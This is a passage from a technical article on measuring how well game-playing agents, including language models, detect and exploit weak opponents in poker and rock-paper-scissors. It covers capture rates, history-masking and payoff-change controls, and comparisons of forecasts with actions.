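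The listed ceiling for Switch, 0.333 chips a hand, is also too low. This bot alternates every 50 hands between a style that bets and bluffs heavily and one that always checks or folds. A best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from the first style and 1 from the second, so an agent that knew when the bot would switch could average 0.625. The 0.333 figure is the ceiling against a bot that averages the two styles' probabilities at every decision.

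For AlphaExploitem's final results, the published figures are enough to work out a pooled capture rate for each group of bots.

| Group of bots | AlphaExploitem | Equilibrium baseline | Ceiling | Pooled capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.38 | 0.079 | 0.406 | 92% |
| Kuhn, held out | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.203 | 37% |
| Leduc, used in training | 1.10 | 0.407 | 1.525 | 62% |
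| Leduc, held out | 1.16 | 0.535 | 1.920 | 45% |

With the corrected ceiling for Switch, the held-out Kuhn figure falls to about 30%.

In Leduc, the program won slightly more chips from the held-out bots than from those it had trained on, but the held-out bots were also easier to win from, and it captured a smaller share of the available winnings. Murgoci and colleagues take the similar chip totals as a sign that what the program learned carried over to new opponents. It did exploit unfamiliar bots, though less fully than the chip averages suggest.

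### When the ceiling is close to the baseline

A capture rate becomes unreliable when the available gain is small, because its standard error is the standard error of the agent's earnings divided by $C - B$. Against the bot that always bets or calls, a best response's earnings have a standard deviation of 1.70 chips a hand. After 1,000 hands with no correction for luck, the standard error of its capture rate is 24 percentage points. Against the bot that always bets its queens, the standard error is about 85 points. To reduce it to 5 points, an evaluator would need roughly 23,000 hands against the first bot and 290,000 against the second.

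An average that gives both bots equal weight would be mostly noise from the second. The evaluator can set a minimum gap before the test and leave out bots that fall below it, or use the pooled rate. Either way, the evaluator should publish the results for every bot, including any left out.

Replacing negative capture rates with zero biases the average upwards. For example, an equilibrium player has a true capture rate of zero against the bot that always bets or calls, but in 1,000-hand matches its measured rate would fall below zero about half the time through bad luck. If the evaluator replaced those scores with zero, the average would be about 9%.

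Errors in the baseline also distort the capture rate more when the gap is small. Murgoci and colleagues calculated the Kuhn baselines exactly but estimated each Leduc baseline from 20,000 simulated hands. For an agent that earned the baseline, an error of 0.03 chips would shift the capture rate by about 1.5 points against their maniac, where the gap is 2.00 chips, and by about 10 points against their rock, where the gap is 0.30.

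### Measuring how fast an agent learns

A single capture rate for a whole match doesn't show when the agent made its gains. An agent that captures half the available gain in every round of a 1,000-round match scores 50%, and so does one that captures nothing for 500 rounds and everything afterwards. The second agent has clearly changed its play, but the first may have followed one fixed strategy.

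Evaluators can separate them by calculating capture rates for different parts of the match. If $u_t$ is the expected payoff of the strategy that the agent uses in round $t$, the capture rate from round $s$ to round $e$ is

$$\kappa(s,e) = \frac{\frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e} u_t \;-\; B}{C-B}.$$

In the example, the first agent's early and late capture rates are both 50%, and the second's are 0% and 100%.

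Li and Huang report a steady-state gain, which is the average gain over the last fifth of the match. In an 800-hand match, their main agent last reconsiders its strategy after hand 640, so the steady-state gain comes from its final strategy. They also report the average over the whole match, because the steady-state gain leaves out what the agent lost while learning.

Evaluators can measure speed by counting the rounds an agent takes to reach the halfway point between the baseline and the ceiling. Half the ceiling is a poor target because equilibrium play may already exceed it, as it does against the bot that always bets its queens. An agent can easily cross the halfway point by luck, so evaluators need to average over many rounds or matches. In Kuhn poker against the bot that always bets or calls, even an average over 50 hands in each of ten matches has a standard error of about 0.08 chips,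 compared with an available gain of 0.22.

The total cost of learning doesn't require a threshold. It is the sum of everything the agent failed to win:

$$L_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (C - u_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_{\text{end}} - u_t) \;+\; T\,(C - u_{\text{end}}),$$

where $u_{\text{end}}$ is the expected payoff of the agent's final strategy. The first part on the right is the cost of finding that strategy. The second is what the agent loses because the strategy is still not a best response. Take the rock-paper-scissors agent that plays randomly for 30 rounds against the 60% scissors bot and then always plays rock. It loses 30 × 0.4 = 12 points while learning and nothing afterwards. The cost is 12 points in a match of any length over 30 rounds, whereas the capture rate improves as the match gets longer.

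A learning curve can also rise for reasons other than opponent modelling. A language model may start below the equilibrium baseline because it misunderstands the game, then improve as it sees how hands turn out. To check for this, the evaluator can run the same agent against an equilibrium opponent, where better basic play would also raise its earnings.

### An agent that learned too fast for the test

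Kingston and colleagues found that their measure of learning could miss an agent that learned well. In their 2,000-hand matches, they compared the agent's average earnings in the first and second thousand hands. They meant this to show how far the gap to a best response had shrunk. The highest possible average against a fixed bot is the same in both halves, so the change in the gap depends only on the change in the agent's earnings.

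None of the language models Kingston and colleagues tested showed clear improvement on this measure. They built an adaptive agent to find out what score a capable learner would get. The agent counted how often the opponent took each action after each sequence of public actions, without using the opponent's cards. It started from the equilibrium frequencies and gave them the weight of one observation. Every 50 hands, it recalculated a best response to its estimates. It played ten matches against each of four opponents in five games.

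Against the Kuhn bot that always bets, the agent won an average of 0.14 chips a hand in the first 100 hands and 0.34 in the remaining 1,900. With a baseline of 0.111 and a ceiling of 0.333, its capture rate rose from 13% to about 100%. The later average is slightly above the ceiling because of luck. Yet the agent's average winnings in the two halves of the match differed by only 0.04 chips a hand.

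The reason is that the agent had finished learning within about the first 100 hands. Suppose an agent earns $u_0$ for its first $k$ hands and $u_1$ from then on, where $k$ is at most 1,000. Its average earnings in the second thousand hands exceed those in the first by

$$\frac{k}{1000}\,(u_1 - u_0).$$

For an agent that improves by 0.20 after 100 hands, this comes to 0.02. Luck can easily explain the difference between 0.02 and the observed 0.04. An agent that understood the bot from the first hand would score zero, the same as one that never learned anything. An agent that took exactly 1,000 hands to learn would score highest.

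Qwen, a 14-billion-parameter language model, even scored higher than the adaptive agent on this measure. When it could see a transcript of recent hands, it improved by 0.06 chips a hand against the always-betting bot. But it also improved by 0.04 to 0.05 against the other three opponents, including the one that played an equilibrium strategy. So its improvement against the always-betting bot is weak evidence that it had learned that bot's habits.

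The results were similar in other games. Against always-betting opponents, the adaptive agent's average after the first 100 hands rose from 0.64 to 0.84 in Liar's Dice and from 2.12 to 2.50 in Goofspiel, a bidding game. The difference between the two halves was 0.02 in Liar's Dice and 0.04 in Goofspiel. It was within 0.04 of zero in 18 of the 20 combinations of game and opponent.

In Leduc, the problem was the agent itself, which lost 0.09 chips a hand to an equilibrium opponent in the first 100 hands and 0.26 afterwards. Its model averaged over the opponent's hidden cards, so it could not represent a player who bets differently with strong and weak hands, and the responses it calculated as best lost chips. Kingston and colleagues conclude that they need a finer record of the first 100 hands and a better adaptive agent for opponents whose play depends on their cards.

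### Scores on the OpenSpiel population

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a score that combines earnings with resistance to exploitation. It uses the 43 rock-paper-scissors bots in OpenSpiel and has two parts, both measured in points per 1,000-round match:

- **Population return** is the agent's average score against a bot drawn at random from the population.
- **Within-population exploitability** is the most that any of the 43 bots wins from the agent on average.

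The aggregate score is the first minus the second. The table shows some of the 2023 results. PopRL and ContRM are trained agents, and Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter language model that is old by 2026 standards.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
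| PopRL | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Biopic (contest entry) | 196.36 | 36.66 | 159.70 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| ContRM | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Phasenbott (contest entry) | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
| Uniform random play | 0.00 | 9.31 | −9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.20 |

None of the trained agents matched Greenberg, a program written by hand more than two decades earlier. Chinchilla won more than Biopic but was easier to exploit, so its aggregate score was slightly lower. Agents that learned only by playing copies of themselves did badly. The best of these was a Q-learning program (a simple form of reinforcement learning) that could see the last ten rounds. Lanctot and colleagues give its aggregate score as 8.10, but subtracting its exploitability of 8.62 from its population return of −0.52 gives −9.14, about the same as random play.

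The true exploitability of random play is zero. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the measured value of 9.31 partly to taking the maximum of 43 noisy averages, since the luckiest bot will appear to have an edge. If each average came from 50 matches, luck alone would produce a maximum of around 8. The three-point gap between Iocaine Powder and PopRL is therefore too small to rank them with confidence.

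The population return has no set ceiling, but Lanctot and colleagues' trained exploiters won an average of 420 points a match, which gives a partial one. By that standard, Greenberg captured at most 69% of the available gain, PopRL 61% and Chinchilla 48%. However, the exploiters had millions of matches to learn from, while an agent in the test has to identify its opponent within 1,000 rounds.

As with chips in poker, a few very weak bots have a large effect on the average. An agent that beat ROCKBOT, ROTATEBOT, COPYBOT and FREQBOT2 by as much as the best bots do, and broke even against the other 39, would have a population return of 93.

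The aggregate score also depends on how much weight exploitability gets. Lanctot and colleagues weight population return and exploitability equally, and say that others could choose differently. With equal weights, Biopic ranks above Phasenbott, but Phasenbott would rank higher if exploitability had less than about 48% of the weight of population return.

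## Telling opponent modelling from strategies that beat weak bots anyway

A high capture rate means that an agent earned more than equilibrium play would have, but an agent can do that without estimating how its opponent plays. It may play every opponent the same way, in a style that happens to work against weak bots, repeat whichever actions have scored well so far, or recognise a script it has met before and recall the right reply. Evaluators can test for each of these by choosing suitable bots and running control matches.

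### One strategy against two Kuhn bots

Suppose an agent plays Kuhn poker against the bot that always bets or calls and the bot that always checks or folds, in equal numbers of matches. The best responses to the two bots are very different, but an agent that forgets every hand as soon as it ends can still do well against both. The table gives the best strategy for such an agent and its average payoffs.

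| Agent's seat and card | What it does | Against always bets or calls | Against always checks or folds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, jack | Bets | −2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| First, queen | Bets | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| First, king | Bets | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Second, jack | Folds to a bet, bets after a check | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second, queen | Calls a bet, bets after a check | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second, king | Calls a bet, bets after a check | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
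| **Average** | | **1/6** | **1** | **7/12** |

When the agent sits second, the bot's first action reveals which bot it is. If it bets, it is the bot that always bets, and the agent can play the exact best response without remembering anything. When the agent sits first, it has to act before it knows which bot it is facing. It bluffs with the jack because bluffing loses an extra chip against one bot but gains two against the other.

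The average ceiling for the two bots is 2/3 of a chip a hand, and this strategy earns 7/12. If the equilibrium baseline is the strategy that never bluffs with the jack, the pooled capture rate is

$$\frac{7/12 - 1/9}{2/3 - 1/9} = 85\%.$$

If the baseline is the equilibrium strategy that bluffs most often, the fixed strategy captures 83% of the total available gain. An agent that knew exactly which bot it faced would earn only 1/12 of a chip more, all of it from not bluffing with the jack in the first seat. Averaging the capture rates for the two bots gives a lower figure, 62.5%, because the fixed strategy captures 25% of the available gain from one bot and 100% from the other. Even 62.5% would look like a respectable result, although the strategy learns nothing from one hand to the next.

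### The fixed pool response

The strategy in the table is the fixed pool response, meaning the single strategy without memory between rounds that earns the most on average against the whole set of bots. For $K$ bots with strategies $y_1, \dots, y_K$, it earns

$$P = \max_x \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} u(x, y_k).$$

Evaluators can compute it with the program they use for best responses, by treating the bot's identity as one more hidden card dealt at the start of the hand. A real bot keeps its style for the whole hand, so the agent can learn from the bot's first action. Computing a best response to a single average bot, which bets half the time at every decision, leaves out that information. In the Kuhn example, this gives 0.46 chips a hand instead of the correct 0.58.

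In games too large for this calculation, researchers can approximate the best response to the mixture. *Strategic Knowledge Transfer* describes a method called Q-Mixing, which takes responses learned separately against each opponent and averages the values they assign to each action.

An evaluator who wants to credit only what an agent gains by telling the bots apart between rounds can replace the equilibrium baseline with $P$:

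$$\frac{\bar u - P}{\bar C - P},$$

where $\bar u$ is the agent's average earnings over all the bots and $\bar C$ is the average ceiling. The strategy that scored 85% now scores zero. A low score on this measure doesn't prove that the agent isn't modelling anyone, though. The fixed pool response comes from knowing every bot in the set, and an agent that starts with no such knowledge may model its opponents well and still earn less in a short match.

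### Bots that make a fixed strategy worthless

A better solution is to choose a set of bots against which no fixed strategy gains anything on average. In rock-paper-scissors, one bot could play scissors 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, with a second bot favouring rock in the same way and a third favouring paper. An agent that always plays rock earns 0.4 points a round from the scissors bot, loses 0.4 to the paper bot and breaks even with the rock bot. Each move comes up a third of the time across the three bots, so every strategy without memory averages zero. An agent that identifies each bot's most frequent move can earn 0.4 points a round from each.

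The general rule follows from the definition of $P$. Let $\bar y$ be the strategy of picking one of the bots at random before each round and playing as it would. Then

$$P = \max_x u(x, \bar y) \;\ge\; v,$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $\bar y$ is an equilibrium strategy. So the evaluator should choose bots that are each flawed but that together average out to equilibrium play.

This works in poker too. In the second seat of Kuhn poker, the equilibrium strategy bets with a jack one third of the time after a check, and calls a bet with a queen one third of the time. Three bots that always sit second can divide these two actions among themselves. All three bet and call with the king, fold the jack to a bet, and check the queen after a check.

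| Bot | Jack, after a check | Queen, after a bet | Agent's best play with a jack | Agent's best play with a king | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | Bets | Folds | Bet | Check, then call | 1/3 |
| Caller | Checks | Calls | Check | Bet | 1/6 |
| Timid | Checks | Folds | Bet | Either | 1/6 |

Averaged over the three bots, no fixed strategy does better than losing 1/18 of a chip a hand, which is the first player's game value. The best possible play against each bot wins 2/9 of a chip a hand on average, so opponent modelling is worth 5/18, or about 0.28 chips a hand. The agent should also bluff with a jack against the bluffer but not against the caller, so learning is visible in its moves as well as its score.

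Psychologists used a similar design in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). People and language models played rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents for 40 rounds each. The opponents reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead, so a reply that beat one of them would not necessarily beat the others.

### Masking the history and swapping it

Evaluators can't always choose the bots, and a balanced set doesn't show which information an agent used. They can find out more by changing what the agent sees from earlier rounds.

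The simplest control is to have the agent play the same bot while seeing only the current round. If its score stays the same, it was not using the history. This control would suit Game Arena, which shows each language model all earlier hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tell the models to play game-theory optimal poker by default and to deviate only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. Without the earlier hands, a model cannot observe those tendencies, so any remaining departure from equilibrium play must come from its own habits or from guesses about typical opponents.

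Removing the history also makes the prompt much shorter, which may change a language model's play for unrelated reasons. The evaluator can avoid this by swapping in a history of the same length and format from a match against a different bot. With the three rotated bots, an agent that has read 100 rounds from the scissors bot should play rock. If it is facing the paper bot, it will lose 0.4 a round on average, while an agent with no history will average zero. A score below the masked score is strong evidence that the agent acts on the content of the history.

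Evaluators should look only at the first few moves after the swap, because the agent soon starts to see how its real opponent plays. They also need to copy whole rounds, including the agent's own moves, because moves such as COPYBOT's make no sense without the moves they respond to.

Neither control can separate opponent modelling from repeating moves that worked before. The history records the agent's wins and losses along with the opponent's moves, so a swapped history would also mislead an agent that only favours successful moves.

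### AlphaExploitem with and without its history

AlphaExploitem is the most complete example of the masking control. Murgoci and colleagues built it from AlphaHoldem, an earlier poker program that learned by playing past versions of itself. AlphaHoldem treats each hand separately. It has one network for the cards and another for the current hand's betting, and combines their outputs to choose an action.

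Murgoci and colleagues added a third part, which processes all the completed hands against the current opponent. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use. Its first stage turns each past hand into a short list of numbers, using both players' actions, the agent's card, any shared card and any card the opponent revealed. Its second stage combines these lists into a single description of the match so far. The program receives no ready-made statistics, such as how often the opponent folds, and no record of what it won or lost, though its winnings could be worked out from the cards and actions. Its network doesn't change during a match, so it can adapt to an opponent only by using this history.

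Murgoci and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the program against three groups of opponents: a league of its strongest past versions, a wider selection of past versions, and hand-written bots. They used seven hand-written bots in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc, including the maniac, calling station and rock, and kept another seven Kuhn bots and twelve Leduc bots for testing. They trained the program eight times in each game from different random starting points. Each run took about 4 hours in Kuhn and 12 in Leduc on one graphics processor.

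They then tested each trained program once with its history and once with the history masked. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand. The fixed pool responses for Kuhn follow from the bots' published action probabilities. The ceiling for the held-out Kuhn bots includes the correction for the bot that switches between two styles.

| Group of bots | Equilibrium baseline | Fixed pool response | History masked | With history | Ceiling |
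|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, used in training | 0.079 | 0.231 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.406 |
| Kuhn, held out | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| Leduc, used in training | 0.407 | not calculated | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.525 |
| Leduc, held out | 0.535 | not calculated | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.920 |

Without its history, the program's winnings fell by about half in Leduc and by more than two thirds in Kuhn. Against three of the four groups of bots, they fell to about what equilibrium play earns. The masked program still captured 12% of the available gain against the Leduc training bots, which suggests it had also learned some habits that beat those bots without memory. Murgoci and colleagues write that the masked program earned noticeably more than equilibrium play against both groups of Leduc bots, but it earned slightly less than equilibrium play against the held-out group.

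Against the Kuhn training bots, the fixed pool response, which has no memory, could earn 0.231 chips a hand, or 46% of the available gain. AlphaExploitem earned well above that when it could see earlier hands, so no fixed strategy can explain its score. Against the held-out Kuhn bots it earned less than the fixed pool response, so the score alone can't rule out a fixed strategy. The masked result can rule one out, because the program earned only 0.03 when it couldn't see earlier hands.

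### Is masking a fair control?

Masking the history may handicap a network that learned to rely on it. AlphaExploitem's training included empty histories, but only at the start of a match, when it may be worth giving up a few chips to learn about the opponent. With its history masked, the program plays every hand as if it were the first, and could keep giving up chips for information it never gets to use. If so, masking overstates the value of the history.

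Murgoci and colleagues call the difference between AlphaExploitem's scores with and without the history a lower bound on what the history adds, partly because the masked program is not forced to play safely and, by their account, exploits weak bots in Leduc more than equilibrium play does. The Kuhn figures don't support this. Against the training bots, masking the history lowered AlphaExploitem's winnings by 0.29 chips a hand. But a good player without memory would earn 0.231 chips a hand, and the unmasked program beat that by only 0.15. About half of the history's apparent value therefore comes from comparing AlphaExploitem with a masked version that plays poorly.

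A fairer comparison is with a network that had no history during training and so learned to play without one. Murgoci and colleagues trained two of these. They trained the first with AlphaHoldem's method, playing only against the league. It won about 0.03 chips a hand from the Kuhn training bots and 0.5 from the Leduc ones. This comparison is weak because the network had never trained against the hand-written bots, whereas AlphaExploitem had.

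The other network had no history but trained against the same opponents as AlphaExploitem, so it could learn a fixed strategy that beats them. Murgoci and colleagues report that AlphaExploitem did better than both networks against every bot. This answers most of the worry about masking, although they show the second network's results only in graphs and don't state how large the advantage was. The two controls complement each other because retraining avoids the risk of putting a network in an unfamiliar situation, while masking avoids comparing two different networks, one of which has an extra part.

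Few evaluators could retrain a commercial language model without a memory. Masking the history is probably less of a handicap for these models, since they regularly answer prompts that contain none, but the evaluator should check that the instructions don't refer to the missing rounds.

### Familiar and unfamiliar scripts

AlphaExploitem captured much less of the available gain against unfamiliar bots than against those it had trained on, and Lanctot and colleagues found a similar drop in rock-paper-scissors. They trained a program called IMPALA against all 43 bots in the OpenSpiel set, and it won about 220 points per 1,000-round match. When they trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, it won 120 to 130. They repeated this with 50 different sets of ten held-out bots, so the drop was not due to an unlucky selection.

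Part of the 220 points therefore came from training against the same bots. A program can recognise a bot from a few characteristic moves and then play a strategy it learned against that bot in training. Lanctot and colleagues encouraged this by also training the program to identify its opponent, which added between 11 and 16 points a match.

The 120 to 130 points against unfamiliar bots are better evidence of learning during the match, though habits the bots share may still have helped. Evaluators can reduce this overlap by holding out whole types of weakness instead of individual bots. For example, they could train an agent only on bots with uneven move frequencies and test it on bots that react to its last move.

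A fixed set of opponents is also a problem if developers use it to improve their agents. In their work on discovering game-playing algorithms, Li and colleagues warn that programs selected for their results against unchanging opponents may become specialised to those opponents' particular flaws. They therefore regularly replace the opponent with the best program found so far. That would not suit a test of exploitation, because the opponents become harder to exploit each time. Evaluators can instead draw new flawed bots for each test.

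### Checking for false detection

An agent may also infer weaknesses that an opponent doesn't have. Evaluators can check for this by including an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, without telling the agent which opponent is which.

The score against the equilibrium opponent is not enough, because many wrong conclusions about that opponent don't lower it. For example, an agent playing Kuhn poker could wrongly decide that the opponent bluffs too much and call every bet with the queen, and its average score would stay the same. Murgoci and colleagues found that AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc, which shows that it made few mistakes that hurt its score much, but not that it read the opponent correctly. The evaluator also has to check from the agent's moves whether it changes its play during the match as much as it does against a flawed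 bot.

Li and Huang limit false detection with a strict statistical test. Against an exact equilibrium opponent, their agent should play its equilibrium strategy from start to finish in at least 95% of matches. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the mix of situations behind each observed frequency stays the same even when the agent changes its strategy. Language models have no such guarantee, so evaluators have to measure their rate of false detection.

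Researchers can also see opponent modelling where there is none. In the brain-imaging study *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, 46 people played rock-paper-scissors with wins, losses and draws fixed in advance at a third each, so nobody could exploit the opponent. Participants repeated their previous move in 27% of rounds, less than the 33% expected by chance. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were modelling the opponent and trying not to be predictable. But avoiding repeats is also a common human habit, so the pattern may have nothing to do with the opponent.

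### Repeating what paid before

A balanced set of bots defeats every strategy without memory, but even a very short memory can be enough to profit from it. Take an agent that repeats its move after a win and otherwise switches to one of the other two at random. Against the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time, it wins often with rock and so keeps returning to it. In the long run it plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, for an average of

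$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times (-0.4) + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.1$$

points a round. It captures 25% of the available gain, and does equally well against the two rotated bots. Yet all it remembers is its own last move and whether it won.

An agent that remembers payoffs for longer can do much better. Lanctot and colleagues tested several learning rules that track how much more the agent would have earned with each move. Agents using these rules won between 48 and 67 points per match on average against the 43 bots. When they kept separate records for each combination of the two players' last moves, they won between 165 and 178. No simple fixed strategy explains these results, because constant moves lose heavily against these bots and uniform play breaks even. But the rules compare payoffs and contain no explicit model of the opponent.

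*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) used bots designed to defeat the habit of repeating winning moves and changing losing ones. In the first experiment, the bot followed rock with scissors, scissors with paper, and paper with rock. In the second, it used the reverse order. Each bot followed its rule in 70% of rounds and otherwise chose at random. Playing the best reply to either bot means changing moves after a win, and against the second bot it also means repeating the move after a loss.

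A player who repeated winning moves and otherwise switched at random would win about 29% of rounds against either bot, while the best reply would win 80%. Sundvall and Dyson's participants, 40 in each experiment, won 49% and 47%. Against a control opponent that could not be exploited, they won about a third, as expected. The participants had therefore learned something about the bots, because the simple habit of repeating wins cannot explain their win rates.

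However, participants may not have learned the bot's rule. Each bot's next move depended only on its own last move, so a player who knew the rule could have applied it equally well after a win, a draw or a loss. Over the two experiments, participants chose the best reply in 60% of rounds after a win, 50% after a draw and 43% after a loss. Perhaps they had learned separate responses to winning and losing, or perhaps losing distracted them from a rule they knew.

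### Changing the payoffs during a match

As long as the payoffs stay the same, there may be no way to tell from an agent's moves whether it is modelling the opponent or comparing payoffs. Suppose the opponent has played move $j$ a total of $n_j$ times. Over those rounds, move $i$ would have earned

$$G_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, n_j .$$

An agent that counts the opponent's moves and computes the best reply will choose the move with the highest $G_i$, but so will an agent that keeps a running total of what each move would have earned and has no model of the opponent.

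The two agents behave differently once the payoffs change. The agent with the counts can combine them with the new payoffs to find the new best reply at once. The other agent's totals are based on the old payoffs, so they now lead it to choose the wrong move.

After 100 rounds against the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time, the evaluator announces that a win with paper will now score 6 points instead of 1. The bot keeps playing as before.

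| Agent's move | Average payoff before | Average payoff after |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 6 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Scissors | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 |

An agent that knows how the bot plays should switch to paper immediately, even though paper has been its worst move so far. An agent that keeps a running total for each move has about +40 for rock and −40 for paper. Paper now gains 0.2 a round on rock, so it would need about 400 more rounds to catch up. An agent that remembers only the payoffs it received may never switch, because rock still scores as well as before.

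The new payoffs also change the equilibrium baseline. If the bot loses the 6 points that the agent wins, the game value for the agent rises to 5/24, or about 0.21 points a round. At equilibrium the agent plays paper only one time in eight, down from one in three, so a switch to paper can't be a move towards equilibrium. An agent that stays with rock gets 49% of the available gain, so the evaluator should look at its moves as well as its score.

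### Making the payoff test reliable

An agent may switch to paper simply because 6 is a large prize. *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* (Spiliopoulos, 2015) shows how an agent might choose sensibly in an unfamiliar game without a model of its opponent. Spiliopoulos trained neural networks to choose an action directly from a game's payoffs, then gave them new types of game. A network like this could respond to the new prize in the same way whoever it was playing.

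The evaluator can check for this by making the same change against a bot that plays scissors 80% of the time and rock and paper 10% each. Paper then earns 6 × 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.2 and rock earns 0.7, so the agent should stay with rock. An agent that switches against the 60% bot but not the 80% bot must be using what it has learned about each bot.

Chance can also mislead a good modeller. With a prize of 6, paper is the better choice only if the bot plays scissors less than about 64% of the time (with the other moves equally common), which is close to the 60% bot's actual rate. After 100 rounds against that bot, an agent that counts perfectly would choose paper in only about three quarters of matches. Raising the prize to 10 would increase this to about 98%, and rock would still be the best reply to the 80% bot.

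The evaluator should tell the agent that the bot will keep following the same fixed rule. Otherwise, the agent might reasonably expect the bot to stop playing rock now that losing to paper carries such a large penalty. Telling the agent also keeps this test separate from tests with bots that switch strategy. The agent's first move after the announcement is the clearest evidence, because the agent has not yet seen any results under the new payoffs. Each match provides only one such move, so the evaluator needs many matches.

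In Kuhn poker, the evaluator can change the bet size. With a 1-chip bet, the best response to the bot that bets and calls only with the king includes bluffing with the jack in both seats. If the bet rises to 3 chips, a bluff in the first seat loses 1.5 chips on average, while checking and folding loses 1, so the agent should stop bluffing there. It should keep bluffing in the second seat, where a bluff still has no risk because a bot that has checked doesn't hold the king and will fold. An agent that just becomes more cautious when the stakes rise would probably bluff less in both seats.

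The nearest existing test, *Transfer of learned opponent models in repeated games*, had people play several different games against the same computer opponent, which could reason only a limited number of steps ahead. They learned to exploit it and carried some of that knowledge over to new games, depending on how sophisticated the opponent was. Changing the rules is a bigger change than changing the prize, but it tests the same thing, because knowing which moves worked in the old game is little help in the new one.

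Judging from computer models of their choices, the participants probably started each game by using what they knew about the opponent and later shifted to repeating whatever had been rewarded. Another study, *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, offers a similar interpretation of the wider research on repeated games, in which learning from rewards explains most of what people do during a game, and beliefs about the opponent help mainly when people have to carry knowledge over to another game. If AI agents behave similarly, the result of a payoff change could depend on when it comes, so evaluators should try it both early and late in a match.

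## Comparing what an agent predicts with what it plays

An agent that gains nothing from a weak bot may have predicted the bot's moves wrongly, or it may have predicted them correctly and failed to act on the prediction. Its earnings alone don't show which happened. Against the bot that plays scissors 60% of the time, an agent that expects mostly paper, and therefore always plays scissors, averages zero. An agent that knows the bot's exact frequencies but chooses its moves at random also averages zero.

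Evaluators can separate the two failures by asking the agent for a forecast. They compare the forecast with the bot's script, then compare the agent's action with the best response to the forecast. Let $f$ be the forecast, $b(f)$ the best response to it, $x$ the agent's strategy and $y$ the bot's. The agent's shortfall from the ceiling $C$ then splits into two parts:

$$C - u(x,y) = \underbrace{C - u(b(f),y)}_{\text{lost through the forecast}} + \underbrace{u(b(f),y) - u(x,y)}_{\text{lost through the action}} .$$

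The table applies this to four agents facing the 60% scissors bot, against which the highest expected score is 0.4 points a round. The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and true probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecast that gives all its probability to moves the opponent never plays.

| Forecast (rock, paper, scissors) | Error | Agent plays | Earns | Lost through the forecast | Lost through the action |
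|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0 | At random | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.40 | Scissors | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | 0.15 | Rock | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.40 | Rock | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The third agent's forecast is wrong, but the error doesn't lower its score because rock is still the best response to that forecast. The fourth agent gets the maximum score even though its forecast should have led it to play scissors. It may play rock against every opponent, or it may have learned something about the bot that isn't in its forecast.

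### What to ask and how to score the answer

In rock-paper-scissors, the evaluator asks the agent for the probability that the bot will play each move next. Asking only for the most likely move loses information, since an agent that thinks the bot plays scissors 45% of the time can give the same answer as one that thinks it always does. Asking for a single move is enough if the bot follows a fixed sequence.

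Early in a match, even a perfect learner's forecast will differ from the script. Suppose the 60% bot has played rock three times, paper twice and scissors five times. A program that starts with one imaginary observation of each move and adds these counts forecasts 31% rock, 23% paper and 46% scissors. Its error is 0.14, though it has made no mistake. Evaluators can run such a program on the same history and report its error next to the agent's.

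A correct forecast can also come from a wrong theory. COPYBOT plays the move that beats the agent's last one, so an agent that always plays rock sees only paper in reply and may conclude that the bot always plays paper. The evaluator can check for this by asking what the bot would play next if the agent had just played scissors, where the right answer is rock.

An agent's action is harder to score when several actions fit its forecast. Every move is a best response to a uniform forecast, and an agent that picks at random between two poker actions will often pick the right one. Evaluators therefore need to compare how often an agent's actions fit its forecasts with how often random actions would.

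### GPT-4 and the alternating opponent

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports that GPT-4 could predict a simple opponent's moves and still not act on the prediction. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, but the experiment is a clear example of the method.

The game was Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose football or ballet and score only if they choose the same. A player gets 10 points for matching on their own favourite and 7 for matching on the other player's. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a bot that alternated between the two, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it matched the bot in half the rounds and scored 50 points. Copying the bot's alternation would have scored 85. (The game is not zero-sum and has several equilibria, so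 there is no single baseline for a capture rate, but the forecast and the best response are still well defined.)

When Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the bot's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5. When it observed the same match instead of playing, it did so from round 3. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite option when they changed the labels, the units of payoff and the cover story.

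They then had GPT-4 predict the bot's move and think through the possible outcomes before choosing its own move. With this prompt, it alternated from round 5 and matched the bot in 80% of rounds. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against GPT-4 with the new prompt coordinated with it more often and scored more than those who played against the ordinary version.

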